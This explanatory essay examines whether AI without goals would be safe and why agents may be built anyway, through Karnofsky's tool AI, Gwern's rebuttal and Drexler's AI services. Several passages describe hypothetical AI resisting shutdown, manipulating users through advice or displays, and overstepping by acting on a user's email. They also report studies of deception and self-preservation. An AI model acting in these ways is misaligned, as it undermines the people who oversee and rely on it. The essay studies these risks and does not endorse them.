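# Researchers who think AI without goals would be safe but expect agents to be built

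## What "safe without goals" means and what is in dispute

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Most accounts of how it could happen involve agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals. Researchers call a system non-agentic, or goal-less, if it answers questions, predicts events or explains data without pursuing a goal in the world. They have long asked whether the danger comes from advanced AI in general or only from agents. The answer matters in practice because developers have some choice about which kind they build.

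Skeptics of catastrophic risk often argue in two steps. They first claim that AI without goals of its own carries a negligible risk of loss of control, since a system that pursues nothing has no reason to resist correction. They then predict that advanced AI will have no goals, however intelligent it becomes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a version of this argument in *What Does AI Want?*. He claims that nearly all scenarios of AI domination assume agents with unified goals, and that nothing guarantees greater intelligence would bring such goals.

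Some researchers who worry about catastrophe accept the skeptics' premise that AI without goals would be safe, or something close to it, but expect agents with goals to be built. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, yet in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours Bengio said that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". Researchers with this view can accept the safety premise without being reassured by it, because if they are right about what will be built, few people will be using the systems it describes.

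The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the standard argument for catastrophe in numbered premises, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. According to this argument, it will be much harder to build systems that pursue what people intend than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will then seek power over humans, and this will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. A skeptic who forecasts that agents will be built needs only the premises about feasibility and incentives, and doesn't have to argue about the rest.

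### Agents, tools, oracles and predictors

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of an AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, does not choose among the proposed definitions and instead uses a loose set of characteristics: an agentic system can accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how to do it, affects the world with little human mediation, and acts as if pursuing a particular objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents by observation, action and goals, and adds that agency comes in degrees.

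A system can have a "goal" in this sense without consciousness or desire. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that reliably moves toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. That pattern is enough for agency, whether or not the program wants to win. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that once a chatbot's role-play can have real effects, for instance through email, it hardly matters whether the chatbot acts for itself or only plays a character who does.

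Several terms for AI that is supposed not to be an agent describe different features. In "tool AI", the term Holden Karnofsky brought into the debate, the system works out options and displays them, and a person chooses and acts. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an "oracle" as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Nick Bostrom first suggested that name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry. A predictor is narrower still, giving probabilities for statements or events without regard to what its answers cause.

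In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They aim to secure this indifference through training, in which developers never reward or select a version of the system for what happened after someone used its answers. Such a predictor can still forecast what an agent will do, including an agent that lies and schemes. Forecasting a liar's next move is a claim about the world and doesn't make the system an agent, but lying in order to change what happens next would.

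An oracle can have goals, although people often use the word to mean "goal-less". Its answers shape what its users do, so an oracle with goals can pursue them through its answers. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of an oracle with the seemingly harmless goal of maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions. One good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also found that controlling an oracle poses considerable challenges, even though it can act only by answering questions. The safety premise is therefore much easier to defend for a predictor than for oracles in general.

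### Degrees of agency

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 analysis treats a system's degree of agency as dependent on its goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence. Affordances are the range of actions the system can take. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

A goal-directed agent, they write, "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". Before anyone specifies a goal, winning and losing are just two ways a chess game can end, and a program that favors winning breaks that symmetry. An image classifier that only learns to match its data has no such preference, but it does if its designer makes one category count double. Since the choice of goal is arbitrary in this sense, the system also needs some lasting internal state to keep track of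 the goal.

On this account, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. A user can also get goal-directed behavior from the untuned model by writing a goal into the prompt. The same network can therefore be goal-directed or not, depending on its later training and the code around it.

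A route planner illustrates how the degrees differ. One version, a tool AI, displays three ways of getting from Ghent to Lyon, with times and prices, and stops. It may have more information about European railways than any travel agent, but a person picks the route and buys the ticket. Another version books the trip once the user has picked a train. It has more affordances because it can spend money, so a mistake can be expensive, but its task still ends once it has bought the ticket.

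Now suppose the user tells a third version of the planner to "keep my travel costs down" for a year. The user has specified an outcome but not the steps, so the planner has to watch prices, remember what it has already done and decide for itself which actions count as helping. It might buy a railcard. If it is intelligent enough and has access to the user's email, it might also move meetings online, decline invitations or talk the user out of a visit home at Christmas, since all of these lower travel costs. This version differs from the one that only displays routes in its goal and in what it can act on, though both could have exactly the same knowledge of timetables.

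A planner that only displays routes can still have goals, though. If a developer tunes it on which screens led users to buy from a partner airline, the planner acquires a preference about what its users do next, and it can act on that preference through the order in which it lists the routes. This is the same difference as the one between oracles and predictors.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system poses a danger of loss of control only if it combines goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence, so removing any one would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". Narrow AI restricts intelligence by limiting the system's knowledge to a single domain. Their own design removes goals and, for redundancy, also cuts affordances to the bare minimum. The claim depends on a conceptual analysis of agency being correct. The word "most" also makes it weaker than the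 skeptics' "negligible".

### Why goals carry the risk argument

The usual argument for loss of control relies on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. The standard example is staying switched on. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a skeptical article, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The year-long route planner cannot cut costs in October if its user cancels it in March, so avoiding cancellation serves its goal, and so does keeping access to the user's credit card. Nobody has to program in these instrumental goals, because they follow from the final goal and some knowledge of what would get in its way. But they arise only if the system has a final goal and acts on it. A planner with no stake in any outcome would have no motive to prevent its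 own shutdown, which is why the safety premise appeals even to people who are otherwise very worried.

The same reasoning gives much less support to the converse, that an agent with final goals will seize power to achieve them. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many personal goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if a getaway were certain, because people have other values that count against robbery. The planner might likewise "benefit" from resisting cancellation and still give more weight to its user's wishes.

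So a person can reject the skeptics' forecast, expect agents everywhere, and remain fairly calm. Experiments have not yet settled the question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence came largely from artificial test settings and covers systems only up to mid-2025.

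### How far the concession goes

When the worried researchers concede that AI without goals would be safe, they mean safe from loss of control, and mainly from its active form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition. The passive form can occur even if the AI has no goals. If governments and firms all followed the advice of the same excellent oracle, and the advice became too complex for anyone to check, they would have given up control to the oracle.

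Small-scale evidence suggests that people can come to over-rely on AI even where it only assists and they formally decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumors unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Both results fall far short of a society handing over its decisions. Uuk and colleagues also allow for a system that has no goals but that people still cannot control, because they cannot predict what it will do.

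People could still misuse an AI that has no goals. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that someone could use even a Scientist AI to design a bioweapon or to write propaganda tailored to swing an election. An honest, well-calibrated system would presumably be better at this than an unreliable one. In their 2026 paper, they explicitly exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, along with harm from honest mistakes the system makes because it had too little data or computing power. An AI without goals could also concentrate power, because a company or government with sole access to a predictor far better than anyone else's would have a large advantage. The predictor's lack of goals would not limit what its owner used it to pursue.

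A system without goals may also be turned into an agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes doing this by taking whatever action the model predicts a capable agent would take. For example, one extra line of code turns a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves into a chess player. Bengio and colleagues describe the general form, in which a user repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back what happened. They note that a user could do this inadvertently. The claim that goal-less systems are safe is therefore not fully separate from the forecast that people will build agents, because the easier the conversion is, the more a goal-less system's safety depends on whether people want agents.

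Some researchers reject even the narrow concession about loss of control because they think a predictor can imitate an agent without anyone intending it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a pure predictor may calculate that a malign superintelligent AI is the most likely source of the text it has to continue, and then output what such an AI would write.

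## Karnofsky's tool AI and Gwern's reply that agents win

Holden Karnofsky, who brought the term "tool AI" into the debate, began much closer to the skeptics than to the worried researchers. In 2011 he was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and donors were asking him about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a small nonprofit that warned of catastrophe from superhuman AI. He thought the general worry deserved more attention than it got, but he couldn't see why the institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. He debated this with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who defended the institute's concerns, in a phone call and several weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

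Karnofsky's model for advanced AI was Google Maps, and he sketched a superhuman version of it as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, and scores each outcome. Its last line reports the highest-scoring action to the user. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of current humans and computers.

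He made the argument publicly in 2012, in a long critique of the institute. A LessWrong user reposted the part about tools as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It describes a tool and an agent as sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can replace "execute" with "display" wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all modern software. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have shown its candidate answers with a score next to each.

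A tool of this kind has no reason to trick anyone. Google Maps may estimate the traffic wrongly and rank a bad route first, but neither of its steps is an instruction to maximize anything in the world. Karnofsky therefore considered it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. He also distinguished tools from the oracles that the institute discussed, which he considered agents locked in a box.

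Karnofsky claimed both that tools would be safer and that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI will work. He argued that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. It also seemed to him, though not with high confidence, that intelligence itself involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them. His critique depends on the forecast that general AI will be a tool by default, because if tools are merely possible, the institute can reply that somebody will build an agent anyway.

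Some people told Karnofsky that competing teams would choose agents to gain power quickly. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory, so the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Tallinn had raised a milder version in 2011, asking whether groups with rival systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the first unscrupulous owner of such a tool to use it to win control of the world anyway. So he had already accepted part of the forecast that agents would be attractive, but was more worried about misuse.

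Other critics had said that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could recommend what to collect and let people decide, and that people could later skip specific steps of human review once the process had clearly worked. This is sensible engineering, but it could also gradually turn a tool into an agent without anyone having decided to build one.

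### Objections from Yudkowsky and Armstrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), and most of the answer concerns safety. Karnofsky's program loops over all possible actions, but even Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes, and a general planner could not come close to checking all possible plans. It would have to search selectively, so the plan it found would depend on which plans its search method could easily generate, and not only on the user's goal. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on human plans to that degree would have to do original research and write its own code, all of which Karnofsky's program covers in one line called "predict".

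Displaying the plan is not trivial either. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the reason for it would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as the tool predicts. If the programmers then require plans that people understand, they give the program something to optimize in the user's mind. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is near and unavoidable, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the tool has literally fulfilled the request at no cost.

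This example applies only if the program chooses its report for the effect the report will have. Karnofsky's program scores actions and then prints the result, but it doesn't score the act of printing. The example does suggest how easily a developer could depart from his design, for instance by tuning the display to make users more satisfied afterwards, but it doesn't refute the design itself. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

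Yudkowsky also disputed the forecast, arguing that Karnofsky had generalized from software that shows things to people, which is the software people notice, while most code runs without human input. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Whether a program consults a human depends on whether the benefit is worth the time and effort, and Yudkowsky thought it usually isn't.

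Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's plan may itself be the problem. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the user's resources. Those resources include the tool, which is intelligent and perhaps very powerful, so for almost any goal, an excellent plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit. The plan could be a complicated scheme that has this as a side effect, or it could involve the user constantly consulting the tool and always following its advice. If someone asked the route planner that only displays options how to keep a year's travel costs down, a truthful answer might be to give the planner a credit card and access to the user's calendar.

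One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do a finite task and then stop would do just that. Armstrong replied that the tool could still suggest "make me an agent" before stopping. Another commenter complained about speculation over unspecified systems, and expected future tools to descend from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong maintained that the argument holds in a toy setup, and said the real question was how far it generalizes.

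I think this argument proves less about tools than its title suggests.

The "want" is a figure of speech, since a tool without goals would only print the plan, and somebody would still have to accept it. Armstrong's argument gives a reason to expect that offers of more agency will look attractive, but the claim that people will accept them is again a forecast about human behavior. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

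### Karnofsky's change of mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) describes going from a skeptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned that they hadn't bothered to state, and his best candidate for such a reason was the difference between tools and agents. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no such body of expert counterargument existed. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds that he saw no AI researchers use his distinction in response to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk.

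Most of this concerns whom to trust rather than whether tools are the right default, and Karnofsky's technical reasons are brief. He thought that with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards, an agent might be much easier and faster to build than a tool. It also seemed to him extremely hard to see how deep learning systems reach their results, and he had counted on a scoring step that people could inspect. He mainly revised his forecast. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

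In 2022, Karnofsky still saw hope in restricting what an AI may do. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, mentions limiting an AI's authority or knowledge, alongside using AI systems to supervise one another. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic. In a 2025 interview summarized by Robert Wiblin, he rejects the common view that developers all wish they could slow down and race only because they feel forced to. If he is right, some pressure toward more capable systems would remain even if an agreement removed the competition.

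### The human check as a bottleneck

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has made the most detailed case that agents will outcompete tools, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern doubts that tools are entirely safe, since people who check answers grow careless and a powerful planner may contain dangerous sub-plans. But Gwern's two main arguments, that agents will be worth more money and that they will be more intelligent, would hold even if tools were perfectly safe.

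The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, including 10 minutes for a person to check the result. If AI does the other 50 minutes of work 100 times as fast, that part takes half a minute and the whole task takes 10.5 minutes, a 5.7-fold gain. As long as the check takes 10 minutes, no improvement in the AI can raise the gain above sixfold. Without the check, the task would take half a minute, making it 120 times as fast as the original.

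The incentive to drop the check therefore grows as the AI improves. Before the speedup, a firm that dropped it would have saved 10 minutes out of 60, and might well have decided that the errors weren't worth it. After the speedup, the check takes up 95% of the time. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If human oversight makes up half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the firm's speed, leaving it far behind rivals that had removed the human. Gwern is therefore not surprised by the trading firm Knight Capital's debacle with its software. Profitable high-frequency trading firms can't keep many humans in the loop, so people may struggle to intervene before the losses mount.

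Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people contributed mostly by preparing openings. Karnofsky had told Tallinn in 2011 that he expected human-computer teams to surpass human ability in any given field before computers did so alone. Chess is consistent with that order, but it also shows that the teams' advantage can end.

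Amdahl's law doesn't account for the value of the check, though, and speed matters much less in some work than in trading. A company that spends years on a clinical trial would lose almost no time by having someone review the AI's proposal for ten minutes first. Firms can also check a sample. In the 60-minute example, reviewing one task in 20 adds an average of half a minute per task, so the average task takes one minute and the firm still gets a 60-fold speedup. But the system acts on the other 19 without review, so sampling is a poor substitute for approval when people can't reverse a mistake, though it can work well when they can.

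Suppose the reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs $10. If checking catches one serious mistake in every 1,000 tasks, it pays for itself only if such a mistake costs more than $10,000. As the system becomes more reliable, the reviewer catches fewer mistakes and the business case for checking gets weaker, even if the remaining mistakes are the worst ones. The firm also counts only the losses it will bear itself. Most of the harm from a loss of control would fall on other people, so a firm could do this calculation correctly and still impose a terrible risk on them.

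Gwern expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", which is a weaker and more plausible claim than saying that agents will inevitably be adopted. Regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of failures across a whole fleet of systems, may still slow or stop their adoption.

The bottleneck argument is also better evidence about affordances than about goals. A route planner that books a ticket without asking can do more than one that displays trains, but its task still ends once it has bought the ticket. An example about YouTube is better evidence about goals. The company had chosen recommendations by predicting the next video a viewer would watch, then switched to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that accounts for the later effects of recommendations. Gwern quotes the work's lead author as calling it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because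 the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The system still only displayed videos, but it had become better at influencing what people did next. This was commercially valuable even though people still decided what to click on.

Gwern suspects the same of Google Maps, Karnofsky's favorite example. Google presumably tests versions of it on users to maximize usage, and drivers who follow its directions change the traffic it then measures. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. He infers how Google tunes the product and doesn't document it, but the mechanism is real enough to make "it only displays routes" a weak guarantee.

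### Whether agents learn better

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important one, and argues that a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, and which experiments to run. For example, suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If the tests are at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to get within about a degree. If it chooses each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only ten, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. In toy problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

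For some skills, a fixed data set may contain almost nothing to learn from. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, since a grip takes a long sequence of finely adjusted movements. A robot that can try its best guess, see the result and try again can gradually learn to grip. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a large set of human games. Gwern credits later self-play with taking it from professional to superhuman level, because the program could explore positions that never appeared in those games. Models that learn only from experts can also fail badly against moves so poor that no expert would play them. A tool without goals could therefore still be dangerous because it gives bad answers in unusual situations.

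But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. It includes choosing a learning rate during training, and it includes attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Neither requires any preference about what happens in the world. Language models use attention even when they are trained only to predict text, so its success isn't evidence that a system needs goals. Much of Gwern's list supports the more modest claim that flexible computation helps. Designers of systems without goals can accept this and use flexible computation too.

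The same goes for some of the data-gathering. A predictor could identify the experiment whose result it predicts with the least confidence, and people could run that experiment, much as Karnofsky proposed in 2012. People could easily run ten tests of a melting point, but they could not practically approve each of the millions of attempts that a robot or a Go program may need. In those cases, the intelligence argument is another example of the human bottleneck. The argument is strongest for skills that take many rounds of trial and error.

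### The claim that an agent can always act as a tool

Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it performs just like a tool, or it can act when acting would do better. The tool's options are therefore a subset of the agent's.

This is correct about the best possible systems, but developers get whatever system their training produces with the data and money they have. Gwern acknowledges this in a caveat that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for the benefits of acting to outweigh the losses from exploring. Gwern also admits that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and use some of their data to learn the extra flexibility.

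A small error rate can be enough to reverse the result. Suppose 100 people consult the route planner, of whom 20 want a ticket and 80 are only looking. A version that books automatically saves each of the 20 buyers €5 worth of trouble, or €100 in total. Each mistaken booking for someone who was only looking costs €50. Two mistakes among the 80 cancel that benefit, so the booking version is worse than the display version if it misjudges more than 2.5% of them. Better training would lower the error rate, and Gwern's claim is about the long run. But the proof doesn't establish how long that is, and it could be long in a field where mistakes are very expensive.

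The comparison also leaves out the tool's user. A traveler knows things about the trip that neither version of the planner does, so an agent should be compared with a tool and its user together. The proof also covers only how well a system performs its task. Tools were appealing because they have no goals to pursue, whereas an agent that acts as a tool does so only as long as it chooses to. So even if agents can match tools at everything useful, they may not be as safe.

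### How the two arguments have fared

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialize more than they compete. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, but argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a predictor on static data, because this is by far the most practical way to turn computing power into ability. Every word of an existing text gives the model something to learn from immediately, while a system that acts has to wait for the consequences, so nobody could train it for trillions of steps. Barak compares the predictor to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and estimates that training it took 99.9% of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5. The later training that turned it into a useful chatbot added only a light adapter.

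The language models of the early 2020s support Barak's view to a considerable extent. They acquired broad knowledge and many skills by predicting text, without acting in the world or running experiments. One contributor to the EA Forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both camps "fairly wrong" on this evidence. The contributor thought AI had become far more general than the tool camp would have predicted, but was surprised that it was also extremely non-agentic, having expected so much general ability to require agency. They still thought AI would probably become agentic later.

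The predictions in Karnofsky's 2011 emails look partly right in hindsight. He doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, since it would seem to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He expected a system that converts a fixed body of data into predictions, which was a good guess about pretraining. But he also thought people would understand how intelligence works before programming it. Instead, the networks learned their own methods, and nobody can point to a separate, readable step in which they list the options and score them.

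The forklift comparison is also out of date, because reinforcement learning has since added a great deal. Developers have used it to train language models to reason at length and carry out long tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. They have also put much more computation into it than they did for GPT-3.5. Even so, a training stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of its contribution, because a small amount of further training can turn a model that knows a great deal about software into one that can finish a program.

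The most recent evidence favors Gwern's idea that systems benefit from generating their own data. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggest that developers may overcome a shortage of good training data by letting models learn from their own interactions, both simulated and real. They also think it plausible that AI already helps to create better training data for its successors. Gwern had also predicted that systems would increasingly help to design themselves, and the recent achievements listed in the report include AI systems that found faster methods of matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computation, and that improved the circuits of production chips.

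A developer can still train a system through trial and error and then use it as a tool. A model that learned to prove theorems from millions of rewarded attempts can print a proof and stop, just as a Go program can display the move it rates highest. The intelligence argument is therefore better evidence about how developers will train AI than about how people will use it. But according to Bengio and colleagues, this kind of training tends to make a system goal-directed. The safety premise might then not apply, because the system could look like Karnofsky's tool from the outside but be closer to an oracle with goals.

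The economic argument has needed fewer corrections. Genewein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect any cognitive tasks that still require humans to become "economic bottlenecks", increasing the pressure to automate those too. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If a task now requires $10 of computing and a $10 human check, after three years at that rate the computing would cost 16 cents and the check would still cost $10.

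Checking may already take longer than doing the work. In one of their examples, an AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to check it. To keep the two-week schedule, a team has to hire many reviewers, rely on automated tests, or accept code that no person has read.

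## Drexler: agents are unnecessary but likely to be built

A team that can't read all the code its AI writes could also have other AI systems check it, each with a narrow job. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, bases his account of advanced AI on arrangements like this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get what they want from superintelligent AI without building a superintelligent agent. He also thought somebody would probably build one anyway.

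Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, and parts of it respond directly to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. At the time, people usually imagined that developers would create a single general-purpose agent, which would then improve itself until it far surpassed humanity. Drexler calls such a system an "AGI agent", after "artificial general intelligence", and his skepticism is mostly about this kind of agent.

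### AI services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. One of his main examples is machine translation, in which the system receives a text, returns it in another language, and stops. A superb translation system might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would apply that knowledge only to the text it was translating.

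Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, and no single system needs to have it. If one AI service can work out what a customer wants, others can design and test a new service to provide it, and another can collect complaints, the collection can keep developing new abilities. He calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services". In a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the core idea as examining how people will develop general intelligence, without assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear along the way.

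Some of the services are agents. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, and a route planner that buys a ticket would also be an agent. His position is less restrictive than Karnofsky's because he accepts services that act, as long as their tasks are limited in scope and time.

The limits matter because they can remove a system's reasons to pursue instrumental goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler points out that this includes tiny goals, such as translating a sentence, as well as the terrible ones that people often cite the thesis to warn about. Acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown next year would not help a system translate a sentence. Developers who train the system to run fast and use little compute will also tend to eliminate any computation it spends on such plans.

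This works well for sentences but less well for long tasks. A route planner told to keep travel costs down for a year also has a limited task, but a year is long enough that avoiding cancellation would be useful. Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

### Research automation without a self-improving agent

Drexler argues that AI progress could speed itself up without the self-improving agent that people usually invoke to explain how AI could suddenly get much better. He assumes that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that people still do in AI research, so each advance will speed up the next. This feedback happens across the whole field, which uses separate tools to design networks, choose training settings and test the results. In 2019 he could already cite programs that had found better network designs and training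 algorithms without rewriting themselves.

A self-improving agent would need all the same abilities, and combining them in one autonomous system would make it harder to build. Drexler therefore expected that automated research might produce such agents but would not be driven by them.

He also argues that if N machines pool their experience, they gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time, and each bears 1/N of the cost of training. Suppose a self-driving car needs 100 million kilometers of driving to learn how to handle a rare danger. One car driving 20,000 kilometers a year would take 5,000 years, but a fleet of 100,000 would take about 18 days. The company could then test the improved software and send it to every car.

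This is a strong reason to expect companies to train AI centrally rather than sell machines that each learn and rewrite themselves. It is much weaker evidence about whether the AI will have goals, because a company can also train one agent centrally and run 100,000 copies of it.

### The claim that general agents "offer no compelling value"

Drexler considers two arguments that AGI agents are practically unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI will almost inevitably produce them, and he means his account of research automation to refute this. The second is that they would be uniquely useful. He replies that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that comprehensive services could do any of this. One service could coordinate the others, so the user would talk to only one assistant. Because the services are separate, developers could test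 each one, collect competing proposals and have some systems look for mistakes in the work of others.

Drexler's claim that comprehensive services can do everything an agent can is partly true by definition, because of the word "comprehensive". According to Drexler, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as infeasible. Gwern's "trivial proof" has a similar weakness. Gwern counts everything a tool can do as a subset of what an agent can do, while Drexler counts everything an agent can do as a subset of what services can do. Both may be right, but a firm would still have to find out whether an agent or services would be cheaper and less trouble. Drexler himself says that time, cost and human effort are among the things that matter in practice.

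Drexler partly agrees with Gwern about speed. He expects competition to push people to hand over "tactical" decisions to AI, as in missile defense and high-frequency trading. But he thinks quality matters more than speed for strategic decisions, and that any system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. US nuclear strategy, for example, took years to plan and revise, yet it allows for an immediate response. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority.

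That is plausible for generals and chief executives, who make relatively few very important decisions. It doesn't help much with the large amount of work between split-second reactions and grand strategy, such as reviewing 500,000 lines of code. The pressure to skip the human check is strong for that kind of work.

A system that gives advice can also influence the world through that advice. Drexler proposes training an adviser to maximize V, the value of the outcome if the client follows its advice, without considering p, the probability that the client will follow it. If refusal is worth nothing, an adviser that maximizes results will maximize p × V, and can do better by making a plan sound more attractive than it is.

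Suppose the route planner can recommend either of two connections. An awkward one would save a traveler €100, but only 40% of travelers would accept it. An easier one would save €60, and 90% would accept it. A planner that maximizes results recommends the easier one, because its expected saving is €54 (0.9 × 60), compared with €40 (0.4 × 100) for the awkward one. It could do even better by misdescribing the awkward connection so that more travelers accept it. Drexler's planner recommends the awkward connection and gains nothing from misdescribing it. But he warns that if developers compete for users, they may select whichever advice people find most appealing, which would bring back the incentive to manipulate people.

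### From recommendation to forecast

Drexler uses the services model both to describe how developers already worked in 2019 and to recommend that they continue. He considered it fortunate that the two coincide, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that doesn't slow them down. He argues that AGI agents have no compelling value, but a few pages later he writes that "it seems likely that AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". Services would make this easier, since a comprehensive set would include one that builds AGI agents.

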